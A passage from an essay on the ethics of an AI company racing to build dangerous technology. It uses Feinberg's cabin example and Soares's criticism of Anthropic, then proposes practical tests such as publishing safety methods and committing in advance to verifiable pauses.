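If the strategy works and the world is safer because A leads, A's but-for contribution to the risk is negative, and its critics can't accuse it of making a catastrophe more likely overall. A would also deserve less blame for speeding up B, since it had a good reason to accept that side effect.

A may still owe something to the people it puts at risk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay the owner. Similarly, if A's system harmed someone, a good argument for building it would not settle who should compensate the victim.

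Soares isn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in the belief that you will do it more safely. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". A company that says it races only because it can't stop the race has admitted that the race is bad, so it should be trying harder than anyone to end it.

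Soares thinks Anthropic falls short. In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject to whether an employee who had recently resigned was mainly worried about Anthropic. Amodei's essays are much more direct about the dangers, and the company has made real sacrifices, so a single interview is limited evidence, though it does show how a leader can have the public's attention and fail to use it.

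"Everything in your power" is a very demanding standard, and a company that took it literally might soon lose its influence. A more practical test is whether the company does what its own argument requires. If A says it leads in order to improve its rivals, it should publish safety methods they could copy. If it leads so that it can use its lead to pause later, it should say in advance when it will pause and let outsiders confirm that it has. If it races only because it can't trust the others, it should be the first to accept an offer that would let them check on one another.
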